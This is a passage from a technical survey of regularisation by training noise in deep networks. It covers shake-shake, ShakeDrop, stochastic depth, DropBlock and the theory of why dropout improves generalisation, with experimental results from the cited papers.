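where x_i is the input to block i, F is the function that each branch computes, W_i⁽¹⁾ and W_i⁽²⁾ are the weights of the two branches, and α_i is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. One number scales a branch's entire output for an image. Gastaldi's idea was to extend data augmentation, which trains a network on shifted and flipped copies of its images, to the representations inside the network. At test time α_i is 0.5.

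In the backward pass, a new random number β_i replaces α_i. Suppose the branches output 4 and 2 at some position and α is 0.25. The block adds 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 to its input, whereas the fixed network would add 3. Correct backpropagation would scale the slope by 0.25 for the first branch and 0.75 for the second. If β is 0.9, the factors are 0.9 and 0.1 instead. The slope is then 3.6 times its correct size for the first branch and less than a seventh of its correct size for the second.

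Gastaldi tested which part of this procedure matters. He trained 26-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 1,800 epochs, with three runs per setting. In his terms, "Even" fixes the factors at 0.5, "Shake" draws new ones, and "Keep" reuses the forward factors in the backward pass. These results are for networks with 32 filters (feature maps) in the first residual block and factors drawn separately for each image.

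| Forward pass | Backward pass | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 4.27% |
| Even | Shake | 4.11% |
| Shake | Keep | 4.09% |
| Shake | Even | 3.47% |
| Shake | Shake | 3.55% |

Shake-Keep is the variant closest to dropout, because its weight updates follow the true gradient of the loss for the network sampled in the forward pass. It lowers the error by only 0.18 points. Using random factors only in the backward pass does no better. The large gains, of 0.7 to 0.8 points, require random factors in the forward pass and a backward pass that does not reuse those random factors.

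The backward pass does not have to be random, however. Shake-Even, whose backward factors are always 0.5, gave the lowest error at this size. It matters that the two passes use different factors. Gastaldi suggests that when the update uses the same proportions as the forward pass, the network can learn to compensate for the disturbance.

Drawing new random coefficients for the backward pass did help in wider networks. With 64 filters, the error was 3.76% without noise, 3.20% with Shake-Even and 2.98% with Shake-Shake. With 96 filters, Shake-Shake lowered the error from 3.58% to 2.86%, the average of five runs that ranged from 2.72% to 2.95%. The best earlier result from a single network was 3.46%, which Gastaldi's small Shake-Even network nearly matched with about a ninth of the parameters. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 16.34% to 15.85% with Shake-Even and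 to 15.97% in a single Shake-Shake run.

The forward and backward weights can also differ too much. When Gastaldi set β to 1 − α, so that the branch with the smaller share of the output always received the larger share of the gradient, even the training error stayed very high. In further tests, the regularisation grew stronger as β moved away from α, and it seemed to increase sharply when the two were on opposite sides of 0.5.

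Gastaldi also found that the two branches' outputs on the test images were less correlated in networks trained with shake-shake, which supports his view that the method forces the branches to learn different things. This result doesn't show that the difference between the branches lowered the error, and he writes that "questions remain on the exact dynamics at play".

### Where shake-shake fails

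Gastaldi removed parts of the network to find out what shake-shake depends on. The method can work without skip connections. In single runs without them, Shake-Even lowered the error from 4.84% to 4.05%, though Shake-Shake lowered it only to 4.59%.

The method stopped working when Gastaldi also cut each branch from two convolutions to one and doubled the number of blocks. The error was 5.17% without noise, 5.09% with Shake-Even and 5.20% with Shake-Shake. The training curves with Shake-Even and without noise were identical. He concluded that the regularisation comes from an interaction between the two convolutions in a branch, but he did not identify the interaction.

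Without batch normalisation, the usual settings made training diverge. Gastaldi switched to a 14-layer network, again without skip connections, kept the backward factors at 0.5, and narrowed the range of α. He ran each setting once:

| Range of α | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no noise) | 9.65% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 8.7% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 7.73% |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | Training diverged |

The gain is large, but the best range is right next to one that fails, so shake-shake without batch normalisation would need careful tuning.

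### ShakeDrop

Many residual networks have only one branch beside the skip connection, so shake-shake cannot be applied to them directly. Yamada and colleagues first tried adapting it as x + αF(x), with a separate β in the backward pass. On a 110-layer PyramidNet, a residual network that widens gradually with depth, this gave a CIFAR-100 error of 77.99%, compared with 18.01% without noise.

They blame the ratio β/α, which measures how far the slope is from its correct size. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.5, the slope is 50 times too large. Unlike a design with a single branch, shake-shake has a second branch whose forward factor is close to 1 when the first branch's is tiny, so the second branch still receives a reasonable update.

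ShakeDrop borrows the random switch from stochastic depth to keep training stable. The block computes

x + (b + α − bα) · F(x)

in the forward pass, and the backward pass uses β in place of α. The switch b equals 1 with a survival probability that follows the linear rule. With b = 1 the factor is 1 + α − α = 1, so the block behaves normally and learns normally. With b = 0, the factors are α in the forward pass and β in the backward pass. Setting α and β to zero gives stochastic depth exactly.

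For PyramidNet the best ranges were −1 to 1 for α and 0 to 1 for β, so a disturbed block can subtract its output. At test time the factor takes its expected value. Because α averages zero, this is the survival probability, as in stochastic depth.

| Network | Data set | No noise | Stochastic depth | Shake-shake | ShakeDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.42% | 24.07% | – | 23.74% |
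| PyramidNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 18.01% | 17.74% | – | 15.78% |
| ResNeXt, 29 layers, two branches | CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 4.13% | 4.64% | 3.91% |
| ResNeXt, 29 layers, two branches | CIFAR-100 | 21.19% | 19.27% | 19.16% | 18.27% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 21.72% | 21.33% | – | 20.88% |
| PyramidNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 21.54% | 21.23% | – | 20.94% |

The CIFAR-100 results probably overstate ShakeDrop's benefit a little, because Yamada and colleagues chose the ranges of α and β by comparing errors on that data set. The results may also understate shake-shake's performance, because training on CIFAR lasted 300 epochs, while Yamada and colleagues recommend training with shake-shake for six times as long as usual. ImageNet is a fairer test, since they reused the ranges from CIFAR and adjusted only p_L. The gains there are smaller but consistent.

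Like shake-shake, ShakeDrop can fail to train without batch normalisation. On a 28-layer Wide ResNet whose branches did not end in batch normalisation, the CIFAR-10 error was 87.6%. Adding that layer made training work, but the error of 4.37% was still higher than the 3.98% without noise. Yamada and colleagues attribute the higher error to the network's shallowness.

Another experiment on PyramidNet replaced the continuous ranges with fixed pairs of values. A disturbed block had equal chances of behaving normally or of flipping the sign of its output and skipping its own weight update (α = −1, β = 0). The CIFAR-100 error was 16.24%, almost the same as the 16.22% with continuous ranges and one draw per mini-batch. When the flipped blocks updated their weights (β = 1), the error was 17.39%. The exact distribution of the noise therefore seems to matter less than protecting a disturbed block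 from harmful updates.

### Stochastic depth in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and pass them through a stack of identical blocks. Each block has an attention step, which combines information across patches, and a small feedforward network, each with a skip connection around it. Stochastic depth can be applied directly to this design, but shake-shake cannot, because there is only one branch beside each skip connection.

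Recent training recipes use stochastic depth for models of all sizes, usually with more noise for larger ones. *ViT-5* (2026) updates the standard vision transformer and trains it on ImageNet with stochastic depth but no ordinary dropout. *DINOv3* (2025) trains a 6.7-billion-parameter model on unlabelled images, mostly from a collection of about 1.7 billion web photographs. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also covers models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a new attention method in several smaller designs, including two sizes of Swin, a transformer that works on local windows of the image. The papers give drop rates, which the table converts to survival probabilities.

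| Source | Models | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| *ViT-5*, first training stage | 22, 87 and 304 million parameters | 0.95, 0.8 and 0.65 |
| *ViT-5*, fine-tuning | The same three models | 0.95, 0.75 and 0.5 |
| *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* | Swin-T and the larger Swin-S | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* | 303 million, 1.13 billion and 6.7 billion parameters | 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 |
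| *DINOv3* | 6.7 billion parameters | 0.6 |

Large vision models thus still use this form of noise, while many language models no longer use dropout. Some researchers omit stochastic depth for experimental reasons. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) leaves it out because randomness that varies by layer or step could complicate the paper's comparison of a standard transformer with one that applies a single block repeatedly.

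Researchers include stochastic depth in training recipes more often than they test it directly, so its presence in a recipe is not evidence that it helps. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-block transformer on ImageNet with the DINOv3 method and lowered the survival probability from 0.9 to 0.7. They froze the trained network and trained a simple classifier on its features. The effect depended on how the learning rate changed during training. Under three schedules that hold the rate constant for most or all of training after a warm-up, lowering the survival probability reduced accuracy by 0.50 to 0.88 points. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, accuracy rose by 0.18 points, while the score for labelling every pixel of an image fell by the same amount. The cosine runs also had twice the peak learning rate, so the shape of the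 schedule may not be the only cause. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically carry over the best survival probability from one training recipe to another.

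## DropBlock

DropBlock acts directly on feature maps, so it can go anywhere in a convolutional network, whereas shake-shake needs parallel branches and stochastic depth needs skip connections. Ghiasi and colleagues took the idea from Cutout, a data augmentation method that blanks out a square of the input image, and applied it to the feature maps inside the network.

### Why dropping single activations is weak

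Suppose an activation in a feature map responds to a dog's ear. Its neighbours cover almost the same patch of the photograph and use the same weights, so they respond to the ear too. If dropout zeroes one of them, the others still pass the information to the next layer. Dropout removes the ear only if it zeroes every activation that responds to it. *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that the chance of this is (1 − p)^j for j such activations, where p is the probability of keeping each one. For a 3 by 3 block of nine activations, that is one in 512 at p = 0.5 and one in a billion at p = 0.9.

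Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, ran into this problem with a network that locates people's joints in photographs. Ordinary dropout before one of the later convolutional layers generally lengthened training but did not prevent overfitting. They explain that a convolution uses the same weight at every position, so in the backward pass the slope for that weight is a sum over positions, and neighbouring positions contribute nearly equal amounts. Dropping one of two neighbours therefore mostly shrinks the sum, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

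Tompson and colleagues' remedy, SpatialDropout, draws one random factor for each feature map and zeroes either the whole map or none of it. They report that it improved performance, especially on a data set with only 3,987 training images.

Independent dropout can still help in convolutional layers, as it did on SVHN. How similar neighbouring activations are also depends on depth. In *DropCluster*, Chen, Gautier and Aydore (2020) measured how much each activation differs from its eight neighbours, compared with an activation from a random position. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. In most first-layer maps, neighbours were much more alike than expected by chance, but this difference faded in deeper layers. That seems somewhat at odds with Ghiasi and colleagues' use of DropBlock in the deeper half of ResNet-50.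 However, their photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the maps at a given depth were larger.

### The algorithm

In training, DropBlock does the following to each feature map:

1. It picks block centres at random. Every position that is far enough from the edge for a whole square to fit becomes a centre with probability γ.
2. It sets a square of b by b activations around each centre to zero.
3. It multiplies the remaining activations by the total number of positions divided by the number that remain, which makes up for the loss.

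At inference the layer returns its input unchanged. The method is essentially ordinary dropout when b = 1 and essentially SpatialDropout when the square is as large as the map. Ghiasi and colleagues tried using the same squares for every map in a layer, but separate squares for each map tended to work better.

The published pseudocode reverses the role of γ. It draws a mask whose entries equal 1 with probability γ, then expands every zero into a dropped square. Read literally, a γ below 1% would make nearly every position a centre and wipe out the whole map. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.ops.drop_block* correctly marks centres with probability γ, expands them into dropped squares, and keeps everything else. A reviewer of the draft by Ghiasi and colleagues asked whether "gamma" in two places meant the keep probability, and in 2026 Müller and colleagues still described DropBlock with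 a factor that keeps a block of weights with probability γ.

The third step can also be interpreted in more than one way. PyTorch computes one scaling factor for the whole mini-batch, so a map that has lost a large square gets the same factor as an untouched one. After scaling, the mask entries average 1 over the batch but not within each map.

### Calculating γ

Users choose p, the share of activations to keep, and calculate γ from it. For a map that is s positions wide,

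γ = (1 − p)/b² · s²/(s − b + 1)².

The first fraction allows for the fact that each centre removes b² activations. The second makes up for the positions near the edge that cannot be centres. For a 14 by 14 map with b = 7 and p = 0.9,

γ = 0.1/49 × 196/64 = 0.00625.

There are 64 possible centres, so a map has 0.4 centres on average. Each centre removes 49 activations, and 0.4 × 49 is 19.6, or 10% of the map's 196.

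The formula is approximate because it counts activations twice where squares overlap. In this example, the true share of dropped activations is about 9.3%. The drop rate also varies widely across the map. An activation in the corner belongs to only one possible square and is dropped in 0.6% of passes, while one in the middle belongs to 49 and is dropped in 26%.

DropBlock also concentrates the dropped activations in a few maps. In any one pass, about 67% of the maps in this example lose nothing, 27% lose one square covering a quarter of their area, and 6% have two or more block centres. Ordinary dropout at the same p would remove about 20 scattered activations from a typical map.

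### Lowering p gradually

Ghiasi and colleagues found that DropBlock does not work well with a fixed p, because a low value hurts learning at the start. They instead started at p = 1 (no noise) and lowered p linearly to its target during training. This raised accuracy for most target values and made the choice of target less critical.

Zhao, Dada and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Structured Dropout*, tested the schedule on a variant that removes the same squares from all of an image's maps. A ResNet-50 without noise reached 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The variant lowered this to 93.11% with a fixed p and raised it to 94.77% with the schedule. The schedule mattered less for ordinary dropout, raising accuracy from 94.50% to 94.70%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early noise only interferes with optimisation, since a network does not start to overfit until later in training.

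### Results on ImageNet

Ghiasi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several regularisation methods and averaged three runs of each. In the table, DropPath removes whole branches, AutoAugment distorts the training images using transformations chosen by an automatic search, and label smoothing trains the network to assign the correct label a probability slightly below 1.

| Regularisation | p | Validation accuracy |
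|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.51% |
| Cutout | – | 76.52% |
| Dropout | 0.7 | 76.80% |
| DropPath | 0.9 | 77.10% |
| Label smoothing | – | 77.17% |
| SpatialDropout | 0.9 | 77.41% |
| AutoAugment | – | 77.63% |
| DropBlock, b = 7 | 0.9 | 78.13% |
| DropBlock, b = 7, with label smoothing | 0.9 | 78.35% |

The networks trained for 300 epochs instead of the usual 90. (Another version of the paper gives 270 epochs and the same accuracies.) Networks without much regularisation overfit in a run this long and get worse towards the end. To keep the comparison fair, Ghiasi and colleagues reported the highest validation accuracy that each network reached at any point.

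The same 50,000 images were thus used to choose the best moment in training, to choose settings such as p, and to measure the result, so the accuracies are probably a little too high for every method. One reviewer of the draft called reporting only validation results "a terrible practice", but softened the criticism after learning that ImageNet's test labels are secret. DropBlock's lead of 0.7 points over SpatialDropout is still large compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.05 points or less for both.

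It is less clear how much of that lead comes from dropping squares. Ghiasi and colleagues applied DropBlock to ResNet-50's last two groups of layers, where the maps are 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. On a 7 by 7 map, a block size of 7 removes the whole map, as SpatialDropout does. On the 14 by 14 maps, they cut γ to a quarter of its calculated value, so only about one map in ten lost a square. They also applied DropBlock to the skip connections, which increased its accuracy, but applied dropout and SpatialDropout only to the convolutional branches. Better evidence for squares comes from a separate test in which they varied only the block size. Larger blocks generally did better than b = 1, with or without noise on the skip connections.

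### Other networks

DropBlock's benefit varies widely between networks. In the table, AmoebaNet-B and EfficientNet-B0 are convolutional networks designed by automated search, and PVTv2-B1 is a vision transformer.

| Source | Network | Data set | Accuracy without DropBlock | Accuracy with DropBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues | AmoebaNet-B | ImageNet | 82.25% | 82.52% |
| Pham and Le | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.5% | 78.3% |
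| Pham and Le | EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Pham and Le | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 60.82% | 62.01% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 64.69% | 65.59% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 94.37% | 95.05% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PVTv2-B1 | CIFAR-100 | 82.38% | 82.26% |

Pham and Le (2021) confirmed the large gain on ResNet-50 with their own implementation in *AutoDropout*, although Le also co-wrote the DropBlock paper. Chen and colleagues compared their CIFAR-100 result with a weak baseline, since Yamada and colleagues' 110-layer network reached about 73% accuracy without any noise.

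Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing gain on PVTv2-B1 to a lack of overfitting: its training accuracy was not much higher than its validation accuracy, so regularisation had little to correct. That explanation can't account for all the small gains. Pham and Le trained a second network to propose patterns of dropped activations, choosing their size, spacing, rotation and location. The best patterns raised EfficientNet-B0 to 77.5% and the Wide ResNet to 96.8%, so both networks had room for improvement and DropBlock's squares were the wrong noise for them. For ResNet-50, the search reached 78.7% with noise in only the first and last residual blocks. But each search took roughly 11,000 hours of training, because it tried 16,384 patterns at about 40 minutes each.

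Chen and colleagues also questioned the square shape. They found that groups of similar activations in the first layer have irregular outlines that differ between feature maps. Their method finds these groups during training and drops each one whole. It reached 63.01% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about 1 point better than DropBlock, and 66.26% on Tiny ImageNet, about 0.7 points better.

### Detecting and outlining objects

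Ghiasi and colleagues also trained RetinaNet, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, on the COCO collection of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects in the right places. Trained from random weights for 150 epochs, RetinaNet scored 36.8 without DropBlock and 38.4 with it, at p = 0.9 and b = 5. When it started from weights already trained on ImageNet, it needed only 28 epochs and scored 36.5.

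A block size of 1 (b = 1) gave most of the improvement, with a score of 37.9. Block sizes of 3, 5 and 7 scored 38.3, 38.4 and 38.2. Ghiasi and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the differences among these larger sizes may be due to chance.

Dropping squares instead of single units helped somewhat more in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On PASCAL VOC 2012, with 10,582 training images, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 47.2% without DropBlock, 51.0% with b = 1 and 53.4% with b = 16. The noise was very strong, at p = 0.2. DropBlock was still no substitute for more data, since a network that started from ImageNet weights reached 74.6%.

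### DropBlock left on at inference

Ghiasi and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks with the noise left on at test time. One was trained without DropBlock, one with b = 1 and one with b = 7, the last two at p = 0.9. They measured validation accuracy while removing either single activations or 7 by 7 squares, at values of p from 1 down to 0.75.

Both networks trained with noise tolerated the loss of single activations, but when the loss came in squares, the accuracy of the network trained with b = 1 fell faster. Training on large blocks thus prepared a network for both kinds of loss. Its tolerance of scattered losses is the more informative result, because a network can be expected to cope with the noise it trained on.

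Ghiasi and colleagues think that a network trained with squares removed has to draw on several parts of the picture, because any one part may be missing. They support this with heat maps of the regions that contribute most to the network's answer. The network trained without noise tends to concentrate on one or a few regions, while the one trained with b = 7 tends to use several. The heat maps cover only a handful of photographs, and readers have to judge them by eye.

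The paper contradicts itself about the network trained without noise. According to the text, this network's accuracy fell faster when it lost single activations than when it lost squares, which "suggests DropBlock is more effective to remove semantic information than dropout". But if squares removed more information, accuracy should have fallen faster with squares. Either the sentence swaps the two block sizes, or the observation is right and the conclusion wrong. The second explanation is plausible because, at p = 0.9, squares leave about nine maps in ten intact in any one pass, while scattered zeros damage almost all of them, and the network had never trained with either. The comparison between the two networks trained with noise does not depend on this sentence. According to the figure's caption, the network trained with b = 7 was more accurate than the one trained with b = 1, whether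 single activations or squares were removed.

Chen and colleagues instead compared DropBlock and stochastic depth on Tiny ImageNet photographs damaged with mild noise or blur. They switched off both methods' random dropping for the test. DropBlock was more accurate on four of the seven kinds of damage and stochastic depth on the other three. They did not report results for a network without regularisation in this test, so it does not show whether DropBlock made the network more robust to such damage.

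## Why training noise improves generalisation, and when it does not

Training noise lowered the test error of most of the networks described so far, but it did little for some and harmed others, such as the 20-layer residual network under stochastic depth. Theory explains part of this pattern. In a linear model, dropout is exactly equivalent, on average, to adding a penalty on large weights. For deep networks, explanations rest on approximations, simplified models and experiments.

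### Dropout in a linear model

Linear regression predicts the target y_i of example i as Σ_j w_j x_ij, where x_ij is the value of input feature j and w_j is its weight. Dropout multiplies each x_ij by its own random factor r_ij, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The squared error on example i is then (y_i − Σ_j r_ij w_j x_ij)².

Averaging this error over the masks takes two steps:

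1. The average of the square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The noisy prediction has the mean p Σ_j w_j x_ij, so the first part is (y_i − p Σ_j w_j x_ij)².
2. The random factors are independent, so the variances of the terms add up. Each factor has a variance of p(1 − p), so feature j contributes p(1 − p) w_j² x_ij².

Adding up all the examples gives

expected error = Σ_i (y_i − p Σ_j w_j x_ij)² + p(1 − p) Σ_j w_j² Σ_i x_ij².

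The first term is the squared error of the fixed network after weight scaling. The second is a penalty on large weights that does not depend on the targets. Ridge regression also penalises squared weights, but it uses the same coefficient for every weight, whereas dropout uses a larger one for weights whose features take large values.

Suppose there is one feature and two examples, with x = y = (1, 2). Without dropout, the best weight is 1, which fits both examples perfectly. With dropout, the expected error is 5(1 − pw)² + 5p(1 − p)w². The fixed network uses the effective weight v = pw, and in terms of v the expected error is

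5(1 − v)² + 5 · (1 − p)/p · v².

This is smallest at v = p, so dropout shrinks the effective weight from 1 to p.

Listing the masks at p = 0.5 confirms the result. With w = 1, the first example has an error of 0 if dropout keeps the feature and 1 if it doesn't, and the second has an error of 0 or 4, so the average total is 2.5. With w = 2, the scaled, fixed network would be perfect, but the training errors are 1 and 4 whatever the mask, for a total of 5. Training therefore settles on w = 1, and the fixed network predicts 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 2.

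The shrinkage only does harm here, because the data contain no noise to overfit. It can help when a small or noisy sample has pushed the weights too far from zero. Unlike the effect of a fixed ridge penalty, the shrinkage does not fade as examples are added, because the penalty grows along with the error term. With one feature, the effective weight is p times the one that fits the data best, however many examples there are.

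If a second feature is an exact copy of the first, splitting an effective weight of 1 evenly between the two halves the penalty. The best total effective weight then rises from p to 2p/(1 + p), which at p = 0.5 is a rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Dropout thus favours spreading a prediction over several features that carry the same information, which fits the idea that it discourages co-adaptation.

### Rare features in logistic models

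Logistic regression predicts the probability q_i that example i belongs to a class, by passing Σ_j w_j x_ij through an S-shaped function. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that dropout again adds a penalty that does not depend on the labels. Their result covers all generalised linear models, a family that includes both linear and logistic regression. For logistic regression the exact penalty is hard to interpret, so they approximated it using only the variance of the noisy total:

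½ · (1 − p)/p · Σ_i Σ_j q_i(1 − q_i) x_ij² w_j².

The factor q_i(1 − q_i) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0475 when it is 95% sure. The penalty on a large weight is therefore small if its feature is absent from most examples and the model is confident about the examples that contain it. A rare but telling word in a film review can meet both conditions. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights would penalise that word's weight as much as any other weight of the same size.

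Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples in each run and averaged the results of 100 runs. On test examples with some active useful features, logistic regression reached 73% accuracy with dropout and 66% with an ordinary penalty, each at its best setting. Over all test examples, the gap was only two points (55% against 53%), because the other examples had no active useful features from which to predict the label.

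In these models, dropout can favour a kind of co-adaptation, which complicates the co-adaptation explanation. Wager and colleagues note in a footnote that dropout favours a rare, useful feature only if it works together with other features to produce a confident prediction whenever it appears. They call such features "positively co-adapted".

Because the penalty does not depend on labels, unlabelled examples can help estimate it. Wager and colleagues used this to improve on the best earlier results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their approximation overstates the true penalty when predicted probabilities are near 50% and understates it when they are close to 0% or 100%, but training with it gave results similar to training with dropout itself.

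### Why deep networks have no such formula

The linear derivation needs only the mean and variance of a sum, because the only operation after the noise is squaring. In a deep network, noise enters at several layers and passes through nonlinear functions before reaching the output. Dropping one unit can switch a ReLU in the next layer on or off, which changes the effect of every mask in later layers. Computing the exact average would take a separate forward pass for each of the 2^n masks on n units, and no general formula simplifies that sum. The gap between the average loss and the fixed network's loss also depends on the labels, so it is no longer a penalty on the model alone.

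Researchers therefore use approximations, as Hayou and Ayed did for stochastic depth, but they disagree about how far these hold. Wager and colleagues linked their penalty to the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) extends this link to neural networks and supports it with numerical experiments. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) argues that studies expressing dropout as a penalty on the original loss are "ill-founded" and that the approximation does not apply in general. That objection does not affect the linear result, which is derived without approximation. For deep networks, penalty formulas are better treated as a guide to what the noise discourages than as a substitute for training with it.

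### The penalty that DropBlock adds

Pal, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout*, found an exact penalty for a simplified DropBlock. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. They divided its hidden units into k blocks of equal size that do not overlap, and dropped or kept each block as a whole. The expected squared error is then the error of the fixed network plus

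(1 − p)/p · Σ_i ‖C_i‖²,

where C_i is the contribution of block i to the outputs on the training set, and ‖C_i‖² is the sum of its squared entries. With one unit per block, this is the penalty for ordinary dropout.

Widening the network can shrink this penalty towards zero. Suppose the blocks must together produce an output of 1, and p = 0.5, so that (1 − p)/p = 1. A single block has a penalty of 1. Ten blocks that contribute 0.1 each have a total penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and a thousand equal blocks have a total penalty of 0.001. Pal and colleagues proved that the same is true of any set of outputs the network can produce. At a fixed p, a wide enough network can produce them with a penalty as close to zero as one likes. Neither dropout nor DropBlock can therefore, on its own, limit what a very wide network of this kind can fit.

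The penalty persists if p falls as the network widens. If p = 0.5 for a single block, the rule that Pal and colleagues propose sets p = 1/(1 + k) for k blocks, which is 0.09 for ten and 0.001 for a thousand. The factor (1 − p)/p then equals k and cancels the reduction in the penalty from splitting the output. The noise is extreme because, on average, less than one block is active in each pass. In practice, people choose p by experiment, and Ghiasi and colleagues used DropBlock at p = 0.9 in layers with hundreds of feature maps or more.

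Under this rule, both methods favour low-rank solutions, in which the network responds to only a few independent patterns in its input. They differ in how they penalise the strengths of those patterns, known as singular values. Dropout's penalty is the square of their sum, so strengths of 3 and 1 give 16, the same as a single pattern of strength 4. DropBlock with two units per block also gives 16 for the single pattern but only 10 for strengths of 3 and 1, so it penalises a network less for using several patterns. Pal and colleagues call this a step towards explaining why DropBlock does better in practice. However, the blocks in their model are arbitrary groups of units with no position in an image, so the result does not test Ghiasi and colleagues' explanation that neighbouring activations carry the same information.

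### Errors that cancel

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derived equations for how a network changes during training with dropout, whereas a penalty describes where training ends up on average. They used a standard setting from statistical physics in which a student network learns from a teacher network. The teacher is a fixed two-layer network that labels random inputs, and each label includes noise with standard deviation σ. The student also has two layers, usually with more hidden units than the teacher, and trains on one new example per step. The equations are exact when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions, and they closely matched a simulation with 50,000-dimensional inputs.

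In the main example, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's weights are the sum of a signal, which points in the same direction as the teacher's weights, and a remainder picked up from noise. The student adds the outputs of its two units. If their remainders are unrelated, the errors partly cancel, and the variance of the total error is half what it would be if the remainders were the same.

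The equations for the start of training show how dropout affects each part:

- The signal in each unit grows in proportion to p, because a unit learns only in the steps in which it is active.
- The squared size of each unit's remainder also grows in proportion to p.
- The overlap between the two remainders grows in proportion to p², because an example pushes both units in the same direction only if both are active.

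The correlation between the remainders is the overlap divided by the squared size, so it starts at about p instead of 1. In a longer run with σ = 0.3 and p = 0.68, each unit aligned less well with the teacher than without dropout, but the student as a whole made substantially smaller errors on new inputs.

The best p falls as the labels get noisier. With two student units and a learning rate of 1, Mori and Mignacco's formula for early training gives a best p of 0.91 with no label noise, 0.78 at σ = 0.3, 0.62 at σ = 0.5 and 0.34 at σ = 1. The best p also falls as the student gets more hidden units, because there are then more errors to decorrelate.

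Part of this early benefit comes from the noise making up for a learning rate that is too large. When Mori and Mignacco optimised the learning rate together with p, the best p at the start of training was 1. In the two-unit example at σ = 0.3, lowering the learning rate from 1 to about 0.59 would make early dropout unnecessary.

Dropout can still help later, when the student reaches a plateau on which every unit has learned the same mixture of the teacher's units. With a very small learning rate, the best p on the plateau is about 0.92 for wide students, although the gain is modest. But too much dropout can keep a student on the plateau. Mori and Mignacco found that when the student has as many units as the teacher, its units never specialise in different parts of the teacher if p is below a critical value. Even so, with very noisy labels (σ = 1), an unspecialised student with p = 0.7 had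 a lower error than a specialised one with p = 0.96.

The analysis explains how dropout can protect against noisy labels, but not how it prevents overfitting to repeated examples, which is the problem it was designed to solve. Every training step in the model uses a new example, so the student cannot memorise its training set. The inputs are also pure random numbers, and the student's second layer does not learn.

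In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) let p vary during training and calculated the best schedule for the same two-unit student. The best schedule uses no dropout at first, while the signal is growing quickly, and then lowers p gradually. With noisier labels, the first phase is shorter and p falls further. Ghiasi and colleagues had already found the same order for DropBlock by experiment.

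### Noise only at the start of training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, proposed early dropout for networks that underfit, meaning they are too small to fit their training data well. Early dropout applies noise at the start of training and then switches it off for good. Early stochastic depth does the same with whole residual blocks.

The idea came from an observation about ViT-T, a small vision transformer. With dropout at p = 0.9, its gradients were smaller than without dropout, yet its weights moved further from their starting point. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare this to a walker who takes shorter strides than another but gets further by keeping a steadier direction. They measured the angle between the gradient of each mini-batch and the gradient of the whole training set. Dropout reduced this angle for roughly the first 1,000 steps and increased it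 after that.

Dropout introduces a trade-off between bias and variance in the mini-batch gradient. Without dropout, this gradient equals the full gradient on average but varies a lot from batch to batch. With dropout, it comes from random sub-networks, so its average is slightly wrong, but it varies less. Early in training, the benefit of lower variance outweighs the harm from bias.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested early noise on small ImageNet models with 5 to 20 million parameters. Mixer-S mixes information between image patches without attention, Swin-F is a small Swin transformer, and ConvNeXt-F is a convolutional network. The table gives validation accuracy.

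| Network | No noise | Dropout throughout | Early dropout | Stochastic depth throughout | Early stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 67.9% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-F | 76.1% | – | – | 75.5% | 76.3% |

Noise throughout training lowered the accuracy of all these networks, by up to six points, while early noise raised it by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Early noise also lowered the final training loss of every network. For ViT-T, the loss fell from 3.443 to 3.394 with early dropout and to 3.435 with early stochastic depth. A method that only prevented overfitting would not lower the training loss, so early noise must have made optimisation easier. The accuracy gains are small, however. A better training recipe alone raised ViT-T to 76.3%, and early dropout added another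 0.4 points.

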